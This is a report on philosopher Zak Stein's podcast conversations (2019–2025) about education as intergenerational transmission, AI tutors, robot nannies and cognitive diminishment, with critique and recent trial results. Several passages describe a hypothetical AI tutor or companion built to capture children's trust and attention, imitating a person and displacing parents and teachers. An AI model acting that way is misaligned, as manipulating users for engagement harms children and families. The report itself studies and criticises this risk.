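# Zak Stein's podcast conversations on AI, education and the future of civilization

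## Who Zak Stein is and why Stein treats education as a question of survival

Zak Stein is an American philosopher of education who argues that a civilization lasts only as long as each generation raises and teaches the next. He studied philosophy and religion at Hampshire College, then did graduate work at Harvard in human development, educational neuroscience and the philosophy of education, under the developmental psychologist Kurt Fischer. He co-founded Lectica, a non-profit that works to reform large-scale standardized testing. According to the biography in The Great Simplification's *Values, Education, AI and the Metacrisis*, he also co-founded the Civilization Research Institute, which studies threats to whole societies, and the Consilience Project, which publishes essays on subjects such as propaganda. His first book dealt with justice in educational testing, and most of his early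 podcast interviews are about his second, *Education in a Time Between Worlds* (2019).

Those interviews begin around 2019, about three years before ChatGPT. Stein's later claims about AI rest on a theory of teaching that he had worked out by the summer of 2020, so this report explains the theory first.

The early hosts belonged to a loose circle of people who thought the present social order was failing and wanted a better one ready to replace it. Emerge's *The Meta-Crisis is a Human Development Crisis*, recorded at Stein's house in northern Vermont around 2019, covered the difference between education and schooling and the erosion of teachers' authority. Musing Mind, in an undated episode from the same period, focused on Stein's policy proposals. The fullest record comes from Jim Rutt, a businessman and former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. Rutt helped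 start GameB, a movement to design a successor to today's competitive, consumer society, and described his listeners as GameB people plus academics, business people and "regular old folks". He makes the objections below bluntly, but as an ally who shared many of Stein's premises and friends.

### From grocery stores to nuclear reactors

Stein uses "education" to mean far more than schooling. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 57*, from June 2020, he defined it as intergenerational transmission, the passing of skills, values and social roles from older people to younger ones. He credited the philosopher John Dewey with the observation that every institution educates. A child learns what food is from a grocery store, although no school puts that in a curriculum, and learns from power and water systems in the same way. A society reproduces itself through all of these institutions.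 Schools are a recent addition, and Stein thinks they were useful for a time but are now decades past their best.

Stein argues that complex societies depend on transmission more heavily than simple ones. His main example comes from a second conversation a couple of weeks later, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 60*. By building nuclear reactors and producing nuclear waste, people also created jobs that require very long training and must be filled for thousands of years. If a pandemic or an economic collapse stopped universities from turning out nuclear physicists, a few deaths could leave nobody who knows how to run the plant. Stein asked listeners to apply the same reasoning to every other role that a modern society has to refill.

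The example's general point holds, though some of its details are shaky. A country that loses the people who understand its dangerous machinery cannot quickly train replacements, and it may need them most during the emergency that interrupted their training. But licensed operators and engineers run reactors, and few of them hold doctorates in physics. Engineers also design deep waste repositories, such as Finland's Onkalo, to need no looking after once they close.

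When Rutt asked whether transmission could fail, Stein answered that it was already failing and perhaps had already failed. He blamed what he calls reductive human capital theory, the habit of treating people's skills as just another input to the economy and schools as the supplier. In his account, the economy also relies on things that families produce unpaid, such as motivation and conscience, but wears families down until they can no longer produce them. He also cited student debt and the fact that Baby Boomers have held senior jobs far longer than their parents did. He said that if old and young drift far enough apart, each side will treat the other as an opponent to outmaneuver, and he thought something like generational warfare had begun.

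This is the weakest part of the case. Debt and blocked careers show that the young have had a bad deal, but not that they have learned less. Stein also moved between the claim that transmission has broken down and a second claim, which came from Rutt. Rutt pointed out that people are more capable than they were in 1850, but that the complexity of their problems has grown even faster, and Stein agreed. If that is right, teaching could be better than ever and still fall short. This second claim is easier to defend than the claim of collapse, though much less dramatic.

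Stein concluded from this that educational failure belongs in the same class of risks as reactor accidents and dangerous new technologies. He said this was how he came to study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something close to it, before he knew the field existed.

Rutt then asked whether oppressive and unjust schooling might turn out to be the right way to keep a society stable, a question he called slightly obnoxious. Stein replied that human nature has limits, as the biosphere does. A totalitarian system might produce skilled people for a while, but fear and trauma wear away the motivation that difficult learning requires, and the surveillance needed to keep everyone in line is expensive. He calls this the "inefficiency of injustice". The Soviet Union is an awkward case for him, since it trained excellent nuclear physicists for decades under a brutal government. Stein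 could answer that several decades are short compared with the life of nuclear waste, which would save his claim but make it very hard to test.

### The metacrisis

Stein uses the word "metacrisis" for the crisis behind the separate ones, whether ecological, geopolitical or local. On The Jim Rutt Show, he explained it with the example of someone walking in the woods. Getting lost is one crisis, and being unable to make a fire when the night turns cold is another. The walker's state of mind underlies both, including what they know how to do and whether they can stay calm. Stein thinks civilization is in the walker's position, and he divides its trouble into four parts.

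- **Capability.** People cannot do what their problems require, because the problems have grown complex faster than human skill has grown.
- **Legitimacy.** People cannot agree on who has the standing to say that a problem has been solved. Rutt's example was the American response to the coronavirus, which he set against the Second World War.
- **Meaning.** People do not know what they are about, as individuals, as nations or as a species. Stein thinks conspiracy theories move into the gap.
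- **Sense-making.** People cannot understand what is happening. This differs from capability because it concerns comprehension, where capability concerns action.

Stein credited the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke for work on meaning and Jordan Hall, a friend of both men, for work on sense-making. To the scheme itself, he mainly contributed the claim that all four are educational, because they lie in people's minds and come before any failure of infrastructure or politics.

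The woods example makes this persuasive because the lost walker has only a mind and some firewood to work with, and no other people to deal with. Governments that fail to cut emissions often understand the problem well enough, but a government that acted alone would give its rivals an advantage, and better-taught negotiators would still face those rivals. Stein partly allowed for this. He insisted that most school reform fails because the surrounding society makes good schools impossible, and that the society has to change first. But if bad institutions cause bad education as much as the reverse, it isn't clear why education should count as the root.

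### Teacherly authority and joint attention

Stein gave legitimacy the most attention of the four parts, through an idea he calls teacherly authority, the legitimate standing that leads a learner to accept guidance from a particular person. In June 2020 he described a relationship in which the teacher knows more than the learner, usually has more power, and acts in the learner's interest. The learner knows that teaching is going on and accepts it, so picking up habits by being near someone does not count. The relationship does not need a school. A parent teaching a child to tie shoelaces has teacherly authority, and so does a mechanic explaining to Stein what is wrong with his car. The two people can swap roles when the subject changes.

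Stein calls it pseudo authority when someone has real power but lacks knowledge. He thinks compulsory schools have produced so much of it that children learn to discount all teachers, including good ones. Standardized tests make this worse, because pupils can see that even a teacher who loves them needs them to score well. Money does similar damage at university. Students who have borrowed heavily are aware of what each hour of class costs, and they expect to be right, as paying customers do, when they ought to want to be proved wrong. Online, people now mistake a large following for knowledge. Eventually, even competent teachers find nobody willing to learn from them.

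Stein grounds all this in joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so. He draws on Michael Tomasello, a comparative psychologist who studied how humans differ from other primates. Stein said that a young monkey may try using a stick its mother has left in an anthill, but monkeys in the wild do not point things out for one another, while most small children will follow a pointing finger. He takes this to be the trait that made human culture possible. He admitted that Tomasello does not put the conclusion in terms of teacherly authority, and that later research may have complicated the finding about pointing.

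In the second conversation, Rutt offered some support for the idea from *How We Learn* by the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who describes very young children following an adult's gaze and treating the adult as someone with something to teach. So the idea has a respectable basis in research on infants. But Stein's claim that the crisis in American politics depends on teacherly authority goes far beyond that research, and he offered little argument for it.

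On The Jim Rutt Show, Stein used the idea to answer Rutt's defense of the internet. Rutt had read every interesting science book in his local libraries by the age of eleven, and said that Google Scholar or Khan Academy's free video lessons would have been a gift to him. Stein agreed that Khan Academy was an incredible resource, but said that information is not yet education and that most education happens in conversation with people who are physically present. He also appealed to the philosopher John Rawls, who judged institutions by how they treat the worst-off. Stein argued that a driven child like the young Rutt would thrive online, but a traumatized or undirected one might get hooked. He compared Facebook to a park where some people play basketball and others sell crack, a comparison Rutt liked and said he would reuse.

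Neither man opposed technology as such. In his book, Stein recommends replacing most conventional schools with local learning hubs, where software matches people who want to learn something with people who can teach it, and the two then meet. He objected to screens taking the teacher's place, and a couple of weeks later he rejected Rutt's suggestion of robot teachers for the same reason.

### The "new man" and who decides

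On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt also read a line from the book saying that a new kind of society would require "a new kind of human". The line had alarmed him. He has what he calls a "no new man" rule, because some of history's worst crimes began as projects to remake people. He named the excesses of the French Revolution, Marxism-Leninism, Nazism and the Khmer Rouge, who were ready to kill a large part of the population to get their new man. He granted that the rest of the book was more careful, and offered a milder version of the idea, in which people and institutions change together.

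Stein accepted that version and said that he now prefers "a new kind of person". He argued that new infrastructure always changes people, whether or not anyone intends it. The electrical grid, for example, produced people who cannot start a fire or find food in the woods. Thinking about what sort of person a new society will form therefore only means taking responsibility for something that happens anyway. He added that he wanted this change to come through education. He opposed biomedical attempts to improve human beings, partly because they would make the modern idea of a person permanent.

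That second part builds on a distinction from the first conversation, between raising children and designing them. Following the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Stein said that an adult who raises a child works with the child toward goals they come to share, while an adult who designs a child acts on the child's biology to get a result the adult has already chosen. He considered much of the prescribing of attention-deficit drugs to schoolchildren to be design. He set aside the clinical evidence, so his argument cannot settle whether the drugs help a given child.

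Stein's reply shows that he isn't proposing eugenics, but it doesn't fully answer Rutt's worry. The regimes Rutt listed used schools, youth movements and re-education as well as killing. And even if electrification changed people without anyone planning it, a deliberate program to form a new kind of person still puts someone in charge of the plan.

Rutt returned to this later in the episode. He had to say the Lord's Prayer every day at school in the early 1960s, and he wanted to know who decides such things. Stein answered that everybody has to, and that communities should choose what to teach through a common process that guarantees some minimum quality. Rutt objected that West Texas would then teach that climate change is a hoax, and that the liberal suburb of Wellesley, Massachusetts, would teach its own nonsense. Stein fully agreed that this would happen under present conditions, but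 said the aim was to change how people think and let them decide what to think. Rutt thought this sounded like a chicken-and-egg problem, since people would need a better education before they could decide well about education. Stein agreed again, and added that a society whose schools have really failed can enter a "death spiral", because the would-be reformers were educated in the same schools.

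Stein's answer to this chicken-and-egg problem is to change the society around schools. The book proposes thirteen "social miracles", which he calls concrete utopias. According to Musing Mind, they include a guaranteed basic income and the demilitarization of the planet. These changes need at least as much political agreement as school reform does, so the same problem remains on a larger scale. He and Rutt discussed them, along with religion, in a third episode. Stein returned in October 2021 to discuss how education differs from propaganda. The Consilience Project's *Propaganda and the Information War* (2021) lists among the topics leaders' failure to educate the public about Covid vaccines when they could have done so without propaganda.

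## From robot teachers to AI tutors, 2020 to 2024

In Stein's second conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, in June 2020, Rutt suggested building robot teachers. He had been thinking about joint attention, and he wondered whether educational technology had gone wrong by relying on screens. A robot can follow a child's gaze and raise an eyebrow. Rutt's example was Kismet, an expressive robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s to study social contact between people and machines. He thought a successor with far better software might trigger the instincts that lead small children to learn from adults. He said he would pass the idea on to friends with a robotics company, but Stein asked him not to.

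### Rutt's case and Stein's replies

Rutt argued mainly from scale, since a company can copy a good robot while a good teacher can be in only one room. He also doubted that there were enough good adults for every child. Because teaching skill varies, he compared the robot with the teacher a child would otherwise get, who may be mediocre. He guessed that by about 2030 the best robot might give many children a better experience of joint attention than a person would. He admitted that the software did not exist yet, but he had once programmed a deer in a virtual world that he said had attention and a rudimentary sort of consciousness, and he had not found it hard.

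The deer doesn't help his argument much. Joint attention requires a partner who knows what the child is attending to, and an animal that attends to its surroundings is far from being one.

Stein saw no reason to simulate joint attention when children could have the real thing. He thought the factory workers who were losing their jobs to robots should be teaching children. He also argued that a computer has no attention to share, so a child who sits in front of one is alone. In his view, a robot also doesn't make choices or live in the child's moral world, so a person who destroyed one would probably have to pay for the damage but wouldn't go to prison for murder.

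Later in the episode he put this more generally, using a scheme from the American writer Ken Wilber. Suppose a boy can't pay attention in school. A researcher could look for causes in his brain, or in the school's air quality and food. But the boy also has an idea of himself as a learner, and the school has a culture in which perhaps nobody pays attention. Somebody has to talk to him to find out about those. Stein thinks a robot has only the outer side, the causes. It can imitate a being that chooses, but when it works properly, prior causes almost completely determine what it does. Many philosophers would answer that a brain is a causal system too, and that people can still choose. Stein did not argue the point and deferred to Forrest Landry, a philosopher who had also been on Rutt's show.

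### Does it matter whether the child knows?

Stein said there is no joint attention as long as the child knows the machine is a robot. Rutt replied that children quickly forget this and think the machine is alive, and that people had become emotionally engaged even with Kismet.

Rutt had the better of this exchange. Stein could keep his claim about whether a machine has attention, because that does not depend on what a child believes. But Rutt was interested in whether the child will follow the machine's gaze, trust it and learn from it, and the child's beliefs matter a great deal there. Stein more or less granted this, saying that somebody could build a very powerful machine for capturing children's attention, but that he didn't see why anybody should.

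His one clever reply was that a robot that taught well would eventually teach the child the truth about their situation, including that somebody had programmed it. This assumes that people stop treating a machine as a person once they know the truth, but a story Stein told four years later suggests otherwise. He told it in March 2024 on The Great Simplification, a podcast whose host, Nate Hagens, mostly covers energy and ecological limits. It concerned Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. When Weizenbaum's secretary tried the program, she promptly asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum later recalled that she had watched him work on it for months, so she knew what it was.

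By then Stein had accepted Rutt's premise. When Hagens remarked that humans attach agency to such machines, Stein answered, "They can't not," and added that children think their teddy bears are aware. By contrast, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 62*, also from June 2020, he had said that he had a relationship with his hammer and his car but would never confuse it with the one he had with his wife. Rutt wanted to build robots because children take to them so easily, but Stein came to think this was the main reason not to build them, since a machine that children can't help trusting may displace the adults they would otherwise learn from.

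His answer about the shortage of teachers has held up less well. A laid-off machinist might be a wonderful teacher of machining but not be good with four-year-olds, and Stein's own idea of teacherly authority requires the teacher to know more than the learner. Somebody also has to pay the teachers. The basic income in his book would free many adults to teach, but relying on it means comparing a hypothetical robot with a hypothetical economy. When Rutt pressed him about ordinary teachers, Stein said only that robot teaching would probably happen and that he found it odd.

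### What Stein wanted software to do

Stein's alternative in 2020 was the network of learning hubs from his book. Its software would arrange in-person classes, which he called "pop-up classrooms". Computers would also hold a huge searchable collection of materials, and a video call could connect five people in one room with five in another. He wanted the screen to lead people beyond it, perhaps to a university researcher or a master carpenter. Both men disliked charter schools where children work at computers in cubicles.

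Stein described the hubs more fully to Hagens in 2024. He credited the basic idea to Ivan Illich's 1970s book *Deschooling Society* and thought machine learning could now make it work much better. Classes would mix ages so that older children taught younger ones, and pupils would learn through jobs the town needed done. An adult might teach biochemistry by having the group clean up a pond. Stein wanted philanthropists to try all this in one city, with a basic income for everyone, and check after three years whether the city was happier, more productive and smarter. A trial would be much better than arguing about the idea, but if the city improved, it would be hard to tell whether the hubs or the basic income had caused the improvement.

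By the end of June 2020, Stein was also worried about who controls the software. In episode 62 he said that curriculum is all about sequence. A child curious about the American Revolution could start with a simple introduction, go on to a particular incident and then study the people involved. YouTube has videos for every step, but its algorithm picks the next one to hold the child's attention and sell advertisements. Stein wanted a teacher to choose one or two videos and then have the class talk about them.

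Rutt, who had spent much of his career developing online products, started designing the app on the spot. Teachers would set a series of videos for each pupil, with class discussion and short quizzes. He thought building it would take at most a hundred person-years, or about $20 million, and he wanted the code to be open so anyone could check it for spying or manipulation.

Stein said companies already sold systems of this kind, and many of them tracked pupils down to the mouse click. He expects somebody to push for any form of surveillance that a technology makes possible. Rutt's open code would expose hidden tracking, but it wouldn't stop a school from openly deciding to record everything. Stein also warned that the app would need skilled teachers, and pupils who accepted them.

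Both men blamed advertising for much of this. Around 1980 Rutt had worked on The Source, an early online service that charged $10 an hour. Its designers tried to get customers what they wanted quickly, because people who ran up bills of several hundred dollars would quit. A company that depends on advertising has the opposite incentive. Stein considers advertising a form of education because it teaches people what is normal and who they should be. He recalled reading the historian Lawrence Cremin on the early days of television, when enthusiasts expected it to spread knowledge and strengthen democracy and sounded almost exactly like internet enthusiasts in the late 1990s.

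In July 2022 Stein extended the argument to technology in general. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 067* covers "nihilistic design", his term for building things without asking what they will lead people to value. One of his examples was the bathroom scale, which gives people an intimate number about themselves that many have come to treat as a measure of their health. Stein said that anorexia is strongly correlated with how common scales are, but added that some societies have scales and much less anorexia. He therefore claimed only that the scale makes a certain way of seeing oneself possible. This weaker claim is sensible, but almost any tool makes some bad habit possible, and a designer needs to know which ones to worry about. According to The Consilience Project's *Ending Nihilistic Design*, the conversation also covered how technology can cause people to lose skills. Stein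 insisted that he was not a Luddite and that any plausible future would be high-tech.

### The AI tutor as catastrophe and as rescue

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Stein was recording an interview that day, and the topics of Deep Transformation's *Zachary Stein (Part 2)* already include AI tutoring, conversations with a virtual Socrates, and the prospect of a non-human entity raising a generation for the first time. He arrived at this warning without ChatGPT, though earlier language models may have influenced him.

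Stein set out his view at length in February 2023, when Steven Parton interviewed him for *Transforming Education to Prevent Catastrophe*, produced by Singularity, a company that runs executive courses on new technology. He said that AI tutors would "either be the thing that saves us or completely destroys us".

In Stein's account, the dangerous kind of AI tutor would know more about a child than any parent could and more about the world than any teacher could. By fitting its knowledge of the world to the child, it would become the most charismatic and loving teacher imaginable, and the child would have less and less use for parents and friends. Stein expected it to go on from teaching to parenting. Eventually machines would raise a generation, and he wondered what those children would learn from them about the humans who came before. He called this a catastrophic break in intergenerational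 transmission.

This break differs from the one he described in 2020, when he feared that children had stopped accepting anybody as a teacher. In this scenario, children readily accept the wrong teacher.

Stein attributes much of the danger to the business model he had discussed with Rutt. If companies sell tutors while competing for attention, as social media companies do, he expects people to split into groups with no shared picture of the world, each held captive by a persuasive machine. He called this "techno-feudalism". He imagined that the United States would have several tutors, perhaps sorted by family income, while China would probably plan its own more deliberately.

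Stein discussed the hopeful side at greater length in a 2023 conversation with Daniel Thorson on Emerge. The episode was titled "AI Tutor Apocalypse", but according to its summary the right design could solve the metacrisis, and several of its later chapters concern a "planetary tutoring system". Stein explained his reasoning most clearly in the Singularity interview, where he told Parton that every other crisis comes down to human decisions, and that people decide as their education has taught them to. If so, a technology that educated everybody well would improve every decision at once. The same premise explains why he finds the bad version so frightening.

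For Singularity, Stein described what was nearly a planetary tutor, a worldwide network of his learning hubs. The AI would do the matching and supply materials. It might also serve as a conversation partner, provided it always made people's time together more valuable. His rule was that no educational technology should ever make human relationships obsolete. Emerge's chapters add guardrails and an AI that users cannot mistake for a person. Stein also wanted designers to start from "first principles and first values", because any tutor raises the question of what a good human being is.

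Stein believes that this question has a real answer. He told Hagens in 2024 that he and his co-authors had listed sixteen basic values, including integrity, intimacy and personhood, and he argued that such values are as real as physical fields. Many philosophers think that some moral claims are objectively true, but far fewer would agree that the universe selects for intimacy. Still, a tutor for the whole planet would have to follow somebody's list. That makes Rutt's question about who decides harder, because a planetary system could make the same mistake everywhere. If West Texas and Wellesley both teach things that are wrong, their mistakes differ and people can compare the results. One of the Emerge chapters is titled "The Emergence of the New Human", which is close to the phrase that had alarmed Rutt in 2020.

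The promise to solve the metacrisis is also hard to reconcile with what Stein told Parton a few minutes earlier, that it has many separate causes, including an economy that extracts without limit from a finite planet. Better education might help people change that economy, but it would not change the economy by itself. Stein discussed both the "dystopian and utopian possibilities" of AI in education again in Parallax's *The Coming of The Supermind*, an undated interview with Andrew Sweeny.

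### Relationships with machines, March 2024

Stein told Hagens in March 2024 that AI in education was his greatest worry, and he spent much less time on the rescue. He now described a gradual path that parents might follow willingly. A personal assistant that holds all of someone's information would grow into a tutor and then into something like a parent, probably through augmented-reality glasses. Some families would buy the tutor so that their children could outcompete others. People would also make a moral case for it, on the grounds that some parents are bad at the job. Stein expected to hear that it is irresponsible to leave a child with a distracted mother when an AI could watch over the child all day. He thought poor families would be the main targets.

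Rutt had made a version of that moral case in 2020, when he pointed out that good teachers are scarce. Stein still had no direct answer for the child whose parents really are negligent. He could point to other adults, as he had in 2020, but that only helps if those adults are there for the child.

He said that the change had already begun among very lonely people, some of whom had formed relationships with AI companions and described their lives as more or less free of humans. He blamed the decision to make ChatGPT use the first person and chat with its users, and said it could have worked in many other ways. AI had been choosing people's news for years, but he thought it entered public culture only when it started talking to them. He argued that if a company mainly wants money, its best feature is something that imitates a human and befriends the user. He therefore wanted AI that doesn't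 simulate people, and he told Hagens that the AI in his learning hubs would never pretend to be a human and talk to anyone. That was stricter than what he had told Parton a year earlier, which left room for the machine to be a conversation partner.

Stein most feared that a generation would be raised more by machines than by people. He compared this with genetic engineering, again following Habermas, who worried that people whose parents had designed them might not see themselves as the authors of their own actions. Stein thought that children who grew up with machines might stop recognizing their elders as the same kind of moral being. He called this "speciation" and believed that people's humanity would then be dead, even though everyone would still be alive.

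Stein presented this as the path society is on, but he had no evidence about where the threshold lies or what happens beyond it, and he admitted that nobody had examined the question before. The comparison with genes is also imperfect, because a child can never undo the edits parents make to an embryo, while a teenager with an AI tutor can still make human friends. Stein would presumably answer that the teenager might no longer want human friends.

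He also argued that no machine can advise a child on how to live, because the good life is a "non-computable problem" that human brains somehow solve. In mathematics, a problem is non-computable when no algorithm can solve every case of it. Nobody has stated the good life as a problem of this kind, so the argument is less rigorous than the term suggests. Human mentors are often wrong about how to live, and people still find their advice useful. But if Stein is right, his planetary tutor couldn't determine what a good human is either, and the people it brought together would have to decide. He also doubted that designers could ever align highly autonomous AI with human values, and took that as a reason not to build it.

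Stein proposed an "AI Emergency Education Act", with billions of dollars for more teachers and new rules on technology for the young. He compared its scale to American spending on schools after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Parton and Hagens each asked him what he would do with a magic wand. In February 2023 he told Parton he would keep children away from social media. In March 2024 he told Hagens he would immediately pause all work on AI, and agreed with him that this would take a magic wand.

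## Lost skills and the pressure to adopt AI in schools, 2025

Stein returned to The Jim Rutt Show in May 2025 for the episode *Zak Stein on K-12 Education in the AI Era*. Five years earlier, he and Rutt had argued about hypothetical robot teachers. By 2025 pupils had chatbots, and Rutt used AI every day, so he could argue from experience. They began with a simple worry that people who let a machine do something for them may lose the ability to do it themselves, or never gain it. They then spent much of the episode on children's emotional bonds with chatbots.

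### Prosthetic and enhancement

Stein is dyslexic. When he was in grade school in the 1980s, his mother bought him a calculator-sized digital dictionary at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. He typed in his best guess at a word, and the device showed him the correct spelling and the definition. This let him write words he had heard but couldn't spell, and he thinks it made him smarter.

Stein calls a tool an enhancement if its users remain more skilled after they put it away. A prosthetic performs the skill for its users, who are no better at it once the tool is gone. He explained the difference with weight training. People who lift weights while taking creatine, a supplement that helps build muscle, keep the muscle when they stop taking it. People wearing a powered exoskeleton can lift the same weights, but not if the exoskeleton breaks.

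Stein's everyday example of a prosthetic was satellite navigation. He and Rutt had both learned to use a map and compass as Boy Scouts. When Rutt trained as a private pilot around 2013, he told his instructors he would not use GPS, and he worked out his wind corrections by geometry. He flew 200 miles alone between three airports with a GPS unit in his bag and never looked at it. Stein pointed out that a student who followed the GPS would have landed at the same three airports with a different skill, and would be in trouble if the signal failed. Stein sometimes uses GPS himself in cities he doesn't expect to visit again.

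The distinction between a prosthetic and an enhancement is useful but harder to apply than the exoskeleton example suggests. Stein also said he wouldn't be where he is without a spell checker, and he never claimed the dictionary had taught him to spell. It may have been a prosthetic for spelling and an enhancement for vocabulary and writing. Many tools probably do both, so a teacher has to decide which skill matters before judging whether a tool is harmful.

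Stein used the phrase "cognitive diminishment" for two losses. Experienced programmers who hand their work to ChatGPT may get rusty. People who have never programmed can use it to produce the same program without learning the skill, and nobody can tell from the program that they lack it. Stein added that they may come to believe they have the skill themselves.

He had discussed similar topics with Hagens on May 12 in The Great Simplification's *AI's Unseen Risks* (2025), released in early June. The episode's description accuses the technology industry of pushing AI into schools "under the guise of 'inevitability'" and warns of a decline in critical thinking. The show's list of topics includes research on GPS and spatial memory, blackouts, and the difference between cheating with AI and using it as a tool. Stein's distinction suggests one way to tell cheating from tool use. A pupil who has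 AI write an essay may hand in work as good as that of a pupil who argues with AI over a draft, but the second pupil is more likely to be able to write the next essay alone.

### Which skills are worth keeping

Rutt objected that nobody can keep every older skill. He can use a map and compass, but he can't find his way by natural signs, as the Native Americans who once lived on his farm could, or cross open ocean like a Polynesian sailor. He could repair his house's wiring and perhaps build a small transformer, but not a big one. He described these skills as a stack, the programmer's word for layers of technology that each rest on the one below. He thought people had to choose how far down to go, and that some depth was useful but some was just fetishizing. He hunts with a bow, but he won't take up stone knapping, or chipping stone into tools, because he doesn't want to injure his knuckles.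 At the other extreme, he knew a woman who followed her car's GPS on the familiar drive home from her husband's office and ended up 50 miles off course.

Rutt had a better argument from his own profession. In 1984 he would not have hired a PC programmer who couldn't read the machine instructions a compiler produced from code and find the compiler's mistakes. Today almost nobody who builds a website to sell roses from their mother's garden needs to know how to do that. Rutt thinks this move to higher levels of abstraction is part of how civilization develops, and he is surely right.

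Stein agreed that this was the question and replied that programmers in some jobs should still be able to work at the lower levels, and that good math teachers still teach arithmetic although everyone has a calculator. He said much less about how to choose which skills to keep. He came closest to a rule late in the episode, when he remarked that GPS takes over something all animals do, while AI tutors take over part of what makes people human. That explains why he would give up map reading before teaching, but it doesn't help a school decide whether to keep teaching long division or handwriting.

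The nuclear reactors he discussed in 2020 suggest a better answer. A country with reactors needs enough people who understand them, but not everyone has to. Similarly, nearly everybody can forget how compilers work as long as somebody keeps training the few who need to know. This reasoning works less well for children, who don't yet know what they will need and who use some skills to learn others. A student who has never built an argument without help will have trouble judging one written by a machine. So schools have reason to protect some basic skills even if few adults use them every day.

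### Artificial Aristotle and the robot nanny

Rutt's other challenge concerned the multipolar trap, in which each competitor must adopt a harmful practice because the others will gain an advantage from it. He credited their colleague Daniel Schmachtenberger with popularizing the term.

He then explained why he thought AI had created such a trap. He said he wrote code seven times faster with it, and a programmer he mentors estimated 30 times. In his view, programmers who refused such tools should learn welding. He had used ChatGPT to value two houses and thought it did far better than the professional appraisers. Twenty minutes of automated research also gave him what he called a master's-level grasp of whatever the Hegelian philosophers on an email list were arguing about.

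Rutt expected the same pressure in education. He guaranteed that every yuppie in town would sign up for an "artificial Aristotle", named after Alexander the Great's tutor, if it made a child much more likely to get into Princeton. His figures are one enthusiast's estimates, but his argument only requires that the tools be good enough to put people who refuse them at a disadvantage.

The Princeton example, though, mixes competition for college places with competition for knowledge. Princeton's places are limited, so if every applicant buys Aristotle, roughly the same number get in and all of them have paid for a tutor. Knowledge isn't limited. If Aristotle teaches calculus well, every child who uses it can be better off, and parents who feel pressured to buy it haven't been pushed into anything harmful. Rutt's story therefore describes a trap only if the tutor does some harm.

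Stein used the example of a robot nanny to describe that damage. He granted that it might do better than a human nanny in the short term, since the child would burn himself on the stove less often and learn three languages. The trouble would come when he was 18 or 19 and most of his socialization, at home and at school, had been with a machine. As in 2024, Stein feared a break with earlier generations, which he called a catastrophic risk that stays more or less invisible until it is too late. Rutt agreed that people are terrible at dealing with such risks because they evolved to worry about starving in the next two months.

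Stein compared the problem to radiation, drawing on *The Politics of Invisibility*, Olga Kuchinskaya's book about public knowledge of radiation's health effects after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. A contaminated tomato looks like any other, so a traditional grower learns that it is dangerous only from a political representative with a Geiger counter, and may not believe the representative or the device. Stein feared that AI in schools could become an industrial accident that ruined "an entire generation of brains" without the people affected noticing anything wrong.

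The comparison explains well why parents might ignore a real danger, especially when they distrust the experts. But the official in the story has a Geiger counter, and scientists knew long before Chernobyl that radiation was harmful. Nobody has an instrument for the harm Stein describes, or has met an adult who grew up this way. Stein relied instead on the record of social media. Rutt accepted that social media had been very bad for children but said of the new chatbots, "We don't know yet." Stein asked why the same group should get the benefit of the doubt a second time. The record of social media is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that this particular harm will occur.

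### What a collective rule would need to do

Rutt's competitive argument only partly applies to the robot nanny. In a typical multipolar trap, such as overfishing, each boat keeps its own catch while all the boats share the loss, so a captain who understands the damage still has reason to keep fishing. With the nanny, much of the damage would fall on the buyer's own child. Parents convinced by Stein would have a selfish reason to refuse it, so a public warning might do more good than it would with fishermen.

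Still, parents would know when to expect the letter from Princeton, while the harm is uncertain and may take years to appear. A child whose parents refuse AI may also find all the other children busy with it. Parents who only half believe Stein would probably buy the tutor anyway. He has shown them what is at stake, but not how to escape the pressure to use AI.

Escaping this pressure would need a rule that binds competing families and schools at the same time. Rutt calls such agreements "accords". Stein's May conversation with Hagens covers collective action, supermajorities and Australia's age limits on social media. A 2024 Australian law requires large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Such a law helps parents who would have refused to allow an account anyway, because their child is no longer the only one without one. A similar limit on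 AI nannies could help parents of small children in the same way.

Schools and universities could instead protect skills by relying on supervised exams that pupils take without AI. Ambitious parents would then have a reason to choose enhancements over prosthetics. But no exam would detect the harm Stein expects from the nanny, and the tutor that produced the best exam results might worry him most.

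Enforcement would be difficult too. Rutt predicted that within two or three years people could run a model at home as good as the best ones of 2025, and he thought a community of 100,000 could afford its own teaching system. A law aimed at a few large companies would then miss much of what children use. Rutt welcomed this development because a few companies would no longer make all the decisions. Stein called it an "auto cult generator", and Rutt admitted he had been about to say the same. Stein was not asking for a ban, and he conceded that no social system has a future unless it adapts to AI.

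Hagens came to agree with much of this. In The Great Simplification's *Hacking Human Attachment* (November 2025), he said he had dismissed the risk a couple of years earlier, when Stein was warning him about it. He now worried that people who hand their thinking to machines would be unable to deal with climate change or energy depletion.

### What trials of AI tutors found

Researchers can't wait years for the nanny's child to grow up, but they can test within weeks whether AI acts as a prosthetic. They can let students learn with AI, then take it away and give them an exam. They also need a comparison group that learned without AI, because Stein compares people only with their former selves. By his standard, a pupil who learned a little from a chatbot would count as enhanced even if classmates without one had learned much more.

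A randomized trial with about 1,000 high-school students by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), summarized in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), produced almost exactly the exoskeleton result. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, did 48% better on math practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on the exam, when nobody had AI. Bastani's team also tested a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers. Students who used it did even better in practice and about as well on the exam as those who had never had AI, so the hints removed the harm but didn't make the tool an enhancement.

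The same paper describes three experiments in which Liu and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result. AI improved people's performance in math and reading, but they did worse and were less persistent when they later worked alone.

Other recent results favor AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied without AI improved by 1.02 standard deviations in a single session (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). Students with access to AI improved by about a quarter more, and a benefit was still present a week later. The researchers compare these gains with a median effect of 0.10 across 747 education trials that used standardized tests. Tests on material students have just studied usually show larger effects, so the comparison favors the new study. Students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first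 test, which may have raised their scores. But they did not rate their own knowledge higher than the other students did, which counts against Stein's worry about false competence.

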